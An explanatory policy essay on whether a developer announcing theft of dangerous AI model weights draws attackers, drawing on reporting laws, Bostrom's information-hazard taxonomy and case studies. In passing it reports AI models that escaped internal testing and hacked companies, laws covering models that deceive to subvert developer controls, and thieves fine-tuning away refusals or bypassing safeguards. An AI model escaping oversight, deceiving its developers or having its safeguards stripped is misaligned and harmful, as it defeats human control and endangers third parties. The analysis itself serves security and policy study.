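# Whether publicly announcing the theft of a dangerous AI model draws attackers to it

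## Stolen model weights and the choice of whom to tell

A trained AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of this file to computers that the developer does not control. A developer that discovers such a theft has to decide whether to tell nobody, tell a government in confidence, or tell the public.

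A public announcement can sometimes help people protect themselves from a stolen model. It may also inform terrorists and criminals that the model exists, that a copy is outside the laboratory, and that someone has managed to break in. This is an attention hazard, a risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, and it is the main argument for keeping a theft quiet. It is hard to judge how serious this risk is, partly because no developer has yet had to make the decision in public view.

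### What a thief gets

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most powerful AI models, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Together, the weights hold what the model has learned, and RAND, a US research institute, describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost, but running the model still takes specialised chips and some skill, so the saving varies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) quotes a claim from earlier security research that in some cases someone who acquired the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of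 its training cost.

A thief who steals model weights copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice for some time. When it does, it has no way to get the copy back. The thief can make more copies and store them offline, so even a police raid that recovered one disk could not show that no others existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same difficulty with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it. If a thief keeps stolen weights private, there is no public copy to remove.

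The developer also cannot repair the stolen copy. When it finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts, it can update the software on its own servers for every user, but a stolen copy stays as it was when it was taken unless the thief alters it.

Thieves have good reason to alter a stolen model. Some of the developer's safeguards, such as filters that screen questions and answers and monitoring that flags suspicious accounts, run on the developer's servers and are not stolen with the weights. Others are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on a chosen set of examples, until it stops refusing. Keeping harmful material out of the original training data holds up better, because it leaves less harmful knowledge for fine-tuning to recover. The *International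 AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. However, it can also remove useful abilities, and it comes too late for a model that already has the dangerous knowledge.

### Misuse that leaves the weights in place

A criminal can misuse a model without having a copy of it, for example by logging in to a hosted model with a stolen password or by finding wording that gets past its refusals. In these cases the developer still runs the model, so it can read the logs, close the account, tighten the filters or, in an extreme case, switch the model off.

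Distillation comes closer to theft. A company sends a hosted model huge numbers of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a warning from three US security agencies that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The result is a different model with different weights, and it learns only what the answers reveal. The developer can stop the process early by blocking the accounts. Distillation also requires a model that outsiders can question, so anyone who wants a model that has never left the laboratory has to take the weights.

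### The record so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it mentions other security breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since. The closest events were hacks carried out by models, with no theft of weights. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describe OpenAI and Anthropic models that got out of internal testing and hacked companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

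An empty record is weak evidence of safety, because it would omit any theft that went undetected or unconfirmed, or that the developer kept secret. Existing defences also give little reassurance. Some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and that some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

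Early government planning has concentrated on preventing theft. In a study of how ready the US government is for AI emergencies, Wasil and colleagues imagine a foreign state stealing a powerful model from an American developer, probably with an insider's help. The developer had planned to pause for some months to work on safeguards, but the thief uses the model to build stronger ones without pausing. The researchers set out a government response, beginning with the first 48 hours, for another scenario in which an AI system slips out of human control, but for stolen weights they discuss prevention instead. They reason that the weights cannot be "unreleased" and that controlling them afterwards might take an agreement among everyone who holds a copy. Their suggestions include locking down the data centre, disrupting the suspected attacker's operations in advance, and moving the most dangerous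 research into a secure national laboratory.

That reasoning seems right about the stolen copy, but it leaves out the people the thief might attack with it. A government or developer can still reach these potential targets' computers, staff and suppliers after the theft, and what the targets do next depends partly on whether anyone has told them about it.

### One theft and three ways to handle it

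In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has trained but not released a model that is strong at hacking and able to help someone make biological weapons. An unknown thief copies the weights, and the laboratory finds out three weeks later. It cannot tell whether the thief works for a state, a criminal group or nobody, or whether anyone else already has the stolen copy. It knows of no one who has been harmed.

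| The laboratory's choice | Who learns of the theft | Who remains unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The laboratory's own investigators; the thief and anyone the thief tells | Governments, unless their intelligence services find out for themselves; likely victims; other attackers |
| Confidential report | The same people, plus the officials who receive the report and anyone they brief | Most likely victims, especially small ones; other attackers |
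| Public announcement | Anyone who follows the news, including likely victims, other attackers and rival laboratories | Only those whom the news does not reach |

A laboratory that keeps the theft secret can repair its security and look for signs that the model is in use, but only with the information it already has. Secrecy also depends on people the laboratory does not control. An employee may go to the authorities or a journalist, and the thief may boast or offer the weights for sale.

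A government that receives a confidential report can do things a company cannot, such as using its intelligence services to trace the thief. It can also warn selected organisations, for example an electricity grid operator or a large hospital chain. It has to keep this group fairly small, because the theft would not stay secret if it also warned the many thousands of clinics, town water utilities and volunteer software projects that have something to protect but hardly any security staff.

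A public announcement reaches them, but it also reaches every criminal and terrorist group that reads the news. It also alerts the thief that the laboratory has noticed, which might make a careless thief more careful. A laboratory that begins with silence or a confidential report can still announce the theft later, but it cannot make the theft secret again after announcing it.

### What the law requires

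One might expect the law to make this choice. In three American states that have passed incident-reporting laws for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, it may well not. The State of California's law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all oblige developers to report any "critical safety incident", and they share a definition of the term. Unauthorised copying of model weights appears in it, but only where the copying "results in death or bodily injury". The definition also takes in three other things:

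- harm from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that uses deception to subvert its own developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

In the hypothetical case, a thief has copied a file and, as far as the laboratory knows, nobody has been injured. On a plain reading, the case does not meet any part of the definition.

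The emergency provisions may not close this gap. All three laws give a developer 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority when it discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But if the theft is not a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone, the 24-hour duty does not begin until then either, even if the laboratory expects imminent harm. Once someone has been hurt, the laboratory may not find out, so the ordinary reporting deadlines may not start. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that one has occurred. If criminals used the stolen model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died, the hospital would see an ordinary extortion attack, which might contain no evidence linking it to the laboratory.

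Legislators in California and New York considered wider wording before narrowing it. California's earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, counted the theft of weights as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Changes to Senate Bill 53 narrowed certain incident categories to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes a version of New York's RAISE Act under which the compromise or release of weights could count as evidence of increased risk. The governor signed the act in December 2025, and an amendment introduced the following month replaced that wording with California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes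 RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think the narrowing was a mistake. They argue that model theft should be reportable even when no harm has followed, since a law that requires reports only after deaths or enormous damage will mostly produce reports of incidents everyone already knows about. This is persuasive for weight theft in particular, because a warning could do the most good between the copying and the first attack.

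Even a reportable theft would not become public through these laws. All three exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials may pass a report to other parts of government, and each state will publish an annual summary, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and they must omit anything that would compromise public safety, national security or a developer's cybersecurity. The reporting rules can therefore compel only a confidential report, but they do not stop a developer from announcing a theft publicly. California's rules for employees who report wrongdoing are somewhat broader than its reporting duty, because the definition that FindLaw reproduces also covers weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property.

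The European Union asks for more in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, among others. Signatories agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists a deadline of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of model weights, and ten days for a death. If the laboratory in the invented case has signed the code, the AI Office should therefore hear of the theft within five days, while officials in California, New York and Illinois may hear nothing until somebody is hurt. The laboratory, or whichever officials it has told, would decide whether to tell a clinic or a water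 utility.

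## What an attention hazard is

The vocabulary of the attention-hazard argument comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogues the ways true information can lead to harm. He calls any such risk an information hazard.

An attention hazard is a risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that anyone could already have looked up. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search through countless ways to do harm for the one most likely to work. A warning that singles out an especially potent method narrows that search. If a country's experts talk mostly about defending against viruses, for example, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. As defenders get better at identifying their worst weaknesses, their conclusions also become more useful to an enemy.

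Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use its own. They say that American concern about bioterrorism had a similar effect on al-Qaeda. A renunciation contains no instructions for making a weapon, so if it influenced Japan at all, it did so by drawing attention to biological weapons.

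### The search in numbers

Suppose an adversary could try 100 avenues of attack, only one of which is potent, and has the staff to examine 5 a year. Choosing at random, it has a 5% chance of reaching the potent avenue in the first year. If a public warning narrows the field to 10 avenues, including the potent one, that chance rises to 5 in 10, or 50%. In general, for an adversary who can examine *k* avenues, a warning that narrows the field from *N* to *n* raises the chance from *k*/*N* to *k*/*n*, up to a maximum of 100%.

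The warning adds 45 percentage points of risk in this example, but that figure depends heavily on the assumptions. A better-staffed adversary who can examine 80 avenues a year already has an 80% chance, so the same warning adds only 20 points. Lewis and colleagues similarly argue that if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, defenders can share easily discovered facts widely, since the attackers probably have them already. They add that publicising even an easy discovery can be risky when the attackers are many and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have made it themselves.

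A warning also helps the adversary less when many avenues are good enough. If 20 of the 100 would serve the adversary's purpose, examining 5 at random gives about a 68% chance of finding at least one, so a warning can raise that chance by at most 32 percentage points. A criminal group that wants money and doesn't much care how it gets the money may be closer to this case than to the search for a single potent avenue.

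Finally, an adversary who finds an avenue may not be able to use it. If only one in 50 adversaries who found the potent avenue could carry out an attack, the warning would raise the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1%. That is a tenfold increase, but the added risk is now less than one percentage point. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, divide the path to harm into awareness, deployment and sustained use. An attacker has to know about a capability and believe in it, turn it into something usable, and then find it worth continuing to use.

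A warning mainly affects attackers' awareness, but it may persuade them as well as inform them. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that a scammer may have to convince a superior that a new method is worth the cost, and that an authoritative third party can supply the argument. The laboratory that built a stolen model would be among the most authoritative sources on it.

The search argument fits a stolen model least well when it comes to deployment. In the numerical example, anyone who finds the potent avenue can pursue it, but a criminal who learns that a thief has a dangerous model still does not have the model.

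### Data, ideas and signals

Bostrom distinguishes attention hazards from several other kinds of hazard, three of which matter here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needed. Sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough to create the hazard. A signaling hazard comes from what an act or statement reveals about the person behind it. For example, serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts crackpots because working on it could make them look like crackpots too.

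An attention hazard differs from an idea hazard in that the audience already had access to the idea. People often confuse the two. In *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a biosecurity expert worries "in particular about attention hazards" but gives the example of the wartime secret that an atomic bomb was possible. That is an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, because outsiders did not know the secret. In an essay on information hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish sort the dangers by whether a bad actor gains a new concept or the details needed to carry it out. They regard attention hazard as a broader category that partly overlaps with both.

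The boundaries between these kinds of hazard are therefore not sharp, but distinguishing them is useful because announcing a theft would involve several at once.

### Five facts in one announcement

A full public announcement of the hypothetical theft would convey at least five facts.

| Fact | Main kind of hazard | What the risk depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Idea, if the laboratory had kept the model secret; attention, if it had not | Whether attackers already knew or assumed this |
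| It can do a certain harm | Idea, if nobody had shown that a model could do it; attention, if earlier models could | Whether attackers already believed that AI could help them |
| A copy is outside the laboratory | Idea, because people now know that someone other than the developer has it | Whether attackers could find the copy, and then buy or steal it |
| Someone broke into this laboratory | Signaling, because its security looks weak | Whether the weakness is still there |
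| This is how the thief got in | Data | Whether the same method would work again, there or elsewhere |

Some facts pose more than one kind of information hazard. No theft of a leading model has been publicly confirmed, so the first announcement of one would also show that such a theft can succeed, which is an idea hazard for every laboratory. Bostrom's term "signaling hazard" fits best when the laboratory itself makes the announcement. If a government names the laboratory, the term applies only loosely because the laboratory is not the sender, though an attacker would presumably draw the same conclusion.

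The data hazard is the easiest to avoid, because whoever writes the announcement can leave out the method. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) similarly disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld their methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests that a company or country may have an interest in telling others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

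An announcement that leaves out the method still carries idea, attention and signaling hazards. People who object to it as an "attention hazard" are usually combining three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

- The idea claim is that attackers would learn something they did not know. It fails if they already knew, so the relevant evidence is what they had read, said or tried beforehand.
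- The attention claim is that attackers would act on something they could have known already. To support it, one would have to show that their behaviour changed after publicity about an old fact.
- The signaling claim is that attackers would take one break-in as a sign that another would work. This requires evidence about what happens to organisations after they admit to a breach, and about how quickly they repair the fault.

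The remedies differ too. A laboratory can reduce the signaling hazard by fixing its security before announcing the theft, but this does nothing about attackers who want the stolen copy. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that remedies can conflict. For example, researchers who discover that criminals could use voice cloning for fraud might avoid the press to keep from giving anyone the idea, but telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number without some public concern.

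A laboratory could easily mistake harm to its own reputation for a danger to the public. Bostrom lists an embarrassment hazard, the risk of distress or lost reputation when embarrassing facts come out, and notes that it often takes the form of a signaling hazard. A laboratory that admits to a theft may lose customers and investors even if no second thief ever tries. That harm is real, but it doesn't justify leaving a hospital uninformed. Bostrom also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, which is a good reason to ask a laboratory that cites an attention hazard whom its silence would protect.

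### Some hard cases

Bostrom thinks even a fact everyone knows can be an attention hazard, because further discussion can make it more salient. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, applies similar reasoning to technical details about dangerous viruses. Each citation of details that are already public seems nearly harmless, but together the citations make those details accessible to everyone.

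The attention hazard must be smaller when the theft is already well known. If a thief had posted the stolen weights on a popular website and newspapers had covered it for weeks, a statement from the laboratory would add little attention. It might still add some credibility by confirming that the files were genuine.

A fact that only experts know is harder to classify, because the kind of hazard depends on the audience as well as the fact. Esvelt discusses a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA fragments bought from a commercial supplier. Specialists in synthetic biology already knew this was feasible, since others had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have connected synthetic yeast chromosomes with dangerous viruses, but news articles about horsepox explained the connection. The coverage was therefore at most an attention hazard for specialists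 but an idea hazard for many other readers.

One expert who spoke to 80,000 Hours doubts that the wider audience matters much. The expert argues that people able to exploit an advance in biotechnology can probably read the scientific literature, and that those who can't read it will struggle to do much with the idea. This argument seems reasonable for horsepox, but it is weaker for a stolen AI model, which might itself supply some of the missing skill, though only to someone who had obtained a copy.

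An announcement might also go unnoticed, for example if the laboratory posts it on a page that hardly anyone visits. Convergence Analysis, a research group, stresses that an information hazard is a risk of harm, so it can exist even if no harm follows. The notice is therefore a hazard to the extent that attackers might find it. It would also help few clinics. The worst outcome would be that attackers read the notice and clinics don't, which is quite possible, since a criminal group may follow security news as part of its work while a small clinic does not.

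If a laboratory misread its records and announced a theft that had not happened, criminals might still look for a stolen copy or test the laboratory's defences. This could do real harm, but the announcement would not be an information hazard, because Bostrom's definition covers only true information.

An exaggerated announcement of a real theft only partly fits the definition. Another expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours thinks the exaggeration is what inspires people. A story about using a garage and two months of work to build a weapon that could kill a billion people sounds exciting to someone who wants to do harm. An accurate account would describe years of expensive work, many obstacles and a good chance of getting caught. If this expert is right, a sober announcement would attract fewer attackers than a dramatic one, and cases in which dramatic coverage inspired somebody are weak evidence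 of how a sober announcement would affect people.

### When concealment attracts interest

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into exploring it. His example is Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book that Bostrom calls rather dull. It became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Crawford and colleagues mention the same pattern by its popular name, the Streisand effect.

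Lewis and colleagues think the danger is greatest when the attempt at secrecy comes late. A public row over whether someone should have released information publicises it, and bad actors learn which approaches the experts fear most. The row may even reward researchers who want notoriety.

This is a good argument against trying to suppress a story that has begun to spread. A laboratory that threatened a journalist, or pressed a website to delete a post about the theft, would confirm that the post mattered. It is a weaker argument against saying nothing from the start, because the effect depends on outsiders noticing the concealment. If the laboratory quietly repairs its network, outsiders may have nothing to notice unless the secret leaks, which would cause problems of its own.

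### The argument for silence, step by step

In AI policy, those who worry about publicity tend to recommend confidential reports rather than complete silence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a US clearing house for reports of dangerous AI abilities. It warns that people without a trusted place to report may go public too early, which "can incidentally flag capabilities to malicious actors". The clearing house would pass reports to government agencies, AI companies and other defenders, to give them as much time as possible before the public found out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) deals with stolen weights more directly. Its framework lists governments, developers and independent experts, but not the public, as recipients of complete reports of unauthorised access to weights or leaks by insiders.

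A laboratory or government that withholds news of a theft as an attention hazard should be able to state its reasons. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a form that a committee would complete and sign whenever researchers withhold something as an information hazard. The committee would have to state who could misuse the material, how and on what scale, how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect. It would also have to state whether redaction or controlled access would help, what level of disclosure it has chosen, and when it will reconsider.

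For the hypothetical theft, the argument against a public announcement might look like this:

1. Some potential attackers do not know about the stolen model, or are not thinking about it, and the announcement would change this sooner than anything else would.
2. What they learned would help them obtain a dangerous model, either by getting hold of the stolen copy or by finding another.
3. The announcement would also convince attackers that the laboratory is easy to break into, while this is still true.
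4. Enough attackers would act on the announcement, and succeed, to cause substantial added harm.
5. This added harm would be greater than the harm that the public and small defenders could prevent if they knew about the theft.
6. No announcement that left out some of the facts, or came later, would do better than keeping the theft from the public.

The argument needs only one of premises 2 and 3, which are alternative routes to the same harm, but it needs all the others. For example, if premise 1 is false, the announcement gives attackers nothing, and if premise 6 is false, the laboratory should publish the better version. Someone who says only that an announcement "could give people ideas" has asserted part of premise 1. Convergence Analysis suggests the term "potential information hazard" when there is no specific reason to expect harm, and that term would suit this objection until someone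 supplies the rest of the argument.

Premise 5 could be false even if the first four were true, because an announcement can help attackers and still help defenders more. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information may far outweigh its harms.

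## Does an announcement tell attackers that a dangerous model exists and can be obtained?

The argument for silence assumes that some attackers do not know about the stolen model, or are not thinking about it, and that the news would help them get a dangerous model. Either assumption could be wrong. A criminal who already knew about the model learns from the announcement only that somebody has taken a copy, which is of little use without a way to reach the thief.

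### Al-Qaeda and its enemies' warnings

Probably the best direct evidence that public warnings can interest terrorists in a weapon comes from documents on an al-Qaeda computer. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul in late 2001. A thief had reportedly taken them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell. ArtsJournal (2004), retelling Cullison's account, reports that the desktop machine held the documents, nearly a thousand text files in all, and that Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been its main user.

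On 15 April 1999, al-Zawahiri sent a message to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, about a book he had been reading on biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that, despite the danger of these weapons, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that anyone could make them from easily available materials. He considered them as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against, and he recommended finding a specialist. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

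This is close to a pure attention hazard, since al-Zawahiri could find the facts in published books and medical journals. The claim that the weapons were easy to make seems to be what impressed him. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who appeared on television in November 1997 with a five-pound bag of sugar. Cohen said that the same amount of anthrax spores, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

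Al-Qaeda struggled to develop a biological weapon. Al-Zawahiri and Atif started a programme in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who looked in Europe for a disease-causing strain of anthrax and for vaccines, but obtained neither and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. There is no good evidence that the group ever had a usable biological weapon.

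Experts disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to making an anthrax weapon. The former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), calls the anthrax project sophisticated and thinks al-Qaeda's leaders meant it for a mass-casualty attack on the United States. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies had estimated. Pita and Gunaratna put more weight on the group's failure to recruit scientists who had access to collections of microbes. They point out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had plenty of money but obtained only a harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

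The message also leaves the cause uncertain, because it is one man's explanation of where an idea came from, and people are often wrong about that. George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought that Aum Shinrikyo's subway attack had sparked al-Qaeda's interest. Mowatt-Larssen emphasises bin Laden's 1998 declaration that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was an Islamic duty. According to Pita and Gunaratna, al-Qaeda adopted a structure in the early 1990s that already included a committee for such weapons, several years before Cohen's television appearance. Perhaps al-Qaeda already wanted a terrible weapon, and the warnings turned its attention to biological ones. That would still be a real effect, and it is the one we would expect from Bostrom's search argument.

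We also can't tell from this case how often warnings have such an effect. Many violent groups must have heard American officials talk about anthrax in the 1990s and done nothing, but a group that never considered a programme leaves no memos about it for a journalist to find. The message does establish that at least one group bent on mass murder paid attention to its enemies' fears and acted on them, which is evidence that the attention hazard is not purely theoretical.

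### What criminals already knew about Mythos

It is hard to imagine a criminal hacker in 2026 overlooking AI the way a terrorist leader in 1999 could perhaps have overlooked biological weapons. AI developers themselves describe in detail what their most dangerous models can do.

Claude Mythos Preview is a good example. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the programme through which Anthropic shared the model with defenders, describes it as far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. The public first heard of it on 26 March 2026, when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally exposed a draft blog post about it in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, the company said the model was far ahead of any other in hacking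 ability and warned that similar models would outpace defenders.

Twelve days later, on 7 April, Anthropic formally announced the model. It judged that the model could find software flaws and chain them together about as well as highly skilled human researchers, so it would not release the model to the public. Selected organisations would use it to repair their software. Within weeks, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla had used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser (Fortune, 2026).

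Anthropic had told criminals who follow the news that a dangerous model, Mythos, existed, what it could do, and that they could not have it. Announcing a theft would also tell them that a copy was outside the laboratory. The reaction to Mythos is therefore a rough test of how much attackers respond to news that a dangerous model exists, without news that a copy has been stolen.

*AI in the underground*, by the security company Sophos, reports that the announcement started discussions among established members of criminal forums. Some did not believe the announcement, and many speculated about what generative AI could do for them. Other threads about AI showed the same mixture of attitudes, and much of the interest was older than the announcement. Criminals were already selling access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and exchanging ways to get round the models' refusals. Since January they had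 increasingly advertised for specialists who could use AI for them.

This suggests that the announcement got criminals talking but changed little else. However, Sophos presents selected posts without counting them, so it could have missed a large rise in interest. It also acknowledges that some criminals may stay off the forums and experiment quietly, and these could well be the more capable ones. At least one group went beyond talk. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that members of a private online forum got into the model without permission on the day of the announcement.

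Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, fraud and research with possible uses in biological weapons. In all but one case, the culprits used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. The exception was a case of distillation, apparently an attempt by the Chinese developer Zhipu to copy Fable's hacking ability. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5.

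Attackers had little chance to use the most dangerous models, so this is weak evidence that they do not care about them. Anthropic never opened Mythos to the public, and it protected both Mythos and Fable with extra safeguards against hacking. *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* (iTnews) reports that a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos-class models worldwide in June, but *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names Cisco and the security company Dragos among early testers that kept the preview version. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, and it can catch misuse only on its own service, so criminals running a stolen copy elsewhere would not appear in its records.

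The Zhipu case is more informative about motives. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, Zhipu's staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Zhipu is a commercial laboratory, not a criminal gang, but a gang might reason the same way, since it wants a model that is good enough for the job and easy to get.

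Many gangs already have access to an AI model that can help with their attacks. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who used Claude to break into a technology provider and take more than a terabyte of data. Gangs with this kind of access have less reason to chase a rumour about stolen weights. A stolen copy would still appeal to them because no company could cut off their access to it, as Anthropic did here by closing the account.

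### Which models an announcement would reveal

For a model like Mythos, announcing a theft would tell attackers almost nothing new about the model's existence or abilities. It would remind them of the model, and al-Zawahiri's message suggests that a reminder can matter. But criminals who discussed Mythos on a forum in April do not need a laboratory's announcement to start discussing it again in December.

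Attackers would learn much more from the announcement if the laboratory had kept the model secret, as it may have done in the hypothetical theft. They would learn both that the model existed and that AI had reached a new level of danger.

A model can also be famous and have an ability its developer has never mentioned. Suppose a company sells a model as a programming assistant and finds in its own tests that the version without safeguards could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Attackers know of the model but have no special reason to want its weights. If the company announced that the stolen model could help people make biological weapons, they would have one. Such an announcement would resemble Cohen's bag of sugar more closely than the Mythos announcement does, because it would connect a familiar thing with an unfamiliar use and make that use sound easy.

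Even then, knowing that such a model exists helps some attackers more than others. A state or a rival developer might learn that a line of research works and build its own model. A terrorist group cannot train a frontier model, so it would still have to obtain the stolen copy or wait for a substitute.

An attacker without access to the stolen model might not have to wait long for a comparable one. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* cites an assessment of the most capable Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute found that they perform on hacking tasks like American models released four to seven months earlier. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so if that gap persists, attackers will be able to download something comparable to a stolen model without finding the thief. The wait could be longer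 for an unusually strong model. GLM-5.2 scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws.

Keeping a model's existence secret quickly becomes less useful. Secrecy matters most in the months just after training, when the developer has not yet released or described the model and nobody else has matched it. If a laboratory discovers an old theft of a model that others have since overtaken, hiding the model's existence is a weak reason to keep the theft quiet.

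### From the thief to a user

An attacker other than the thief who believes the stolen model exists still has to get a copy and run it. The thief must pass a copy on (with probability *p*), the attacker must find it (*f*), and the attacker must have the hardware and skill to run it (*r*). If *f* and *r* each assume that the earlier steps have happened, the chance that the attacker ends up with a working model is *p* × *f* × *r*.

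An announcement mostly affects *f*, the chance of finding the copy. How much this matters depends on the other two numbers. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Thief passes it on | Group finds it, without and with an announcement | Group can run it | Group has a working model, without and with an announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state has the copy | 2% | 5%, 10% | 20% | 0.02%, 0.04% |
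| A criminal is trying to sell it | 50% | 5%, 10% | 20% | 0.5%, 1% |
| It is online but few people have noticed | 100% | 10%, 90% | 20% | 2%, 18% |
| It is online and widely reported | 100% | 90%, 95% | 20% | 18%, 19% |

In the first two rows, the announcement doubles the risk from each group but adds only 0.02 and 0.5 percentage points. In the third row, it adds 16 points. On these assumptions, publicity is most dangerous when anyone could download the model but hardly anyone knows it.

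In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers what different thieves might want. A state could use a stolen model for surveillance or weapons work, or to speed up its own AI research. It might also sell the model to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, although Banerjee doubts that weights would be worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

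Publishing the weights would be a strange choice for a state. The state would give up its advantage, and it would risk a diplomatic crisis because the developer could probably identify its own model. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to give a particular response to a secret phrase, then test a suspected copy by entering the phrase.

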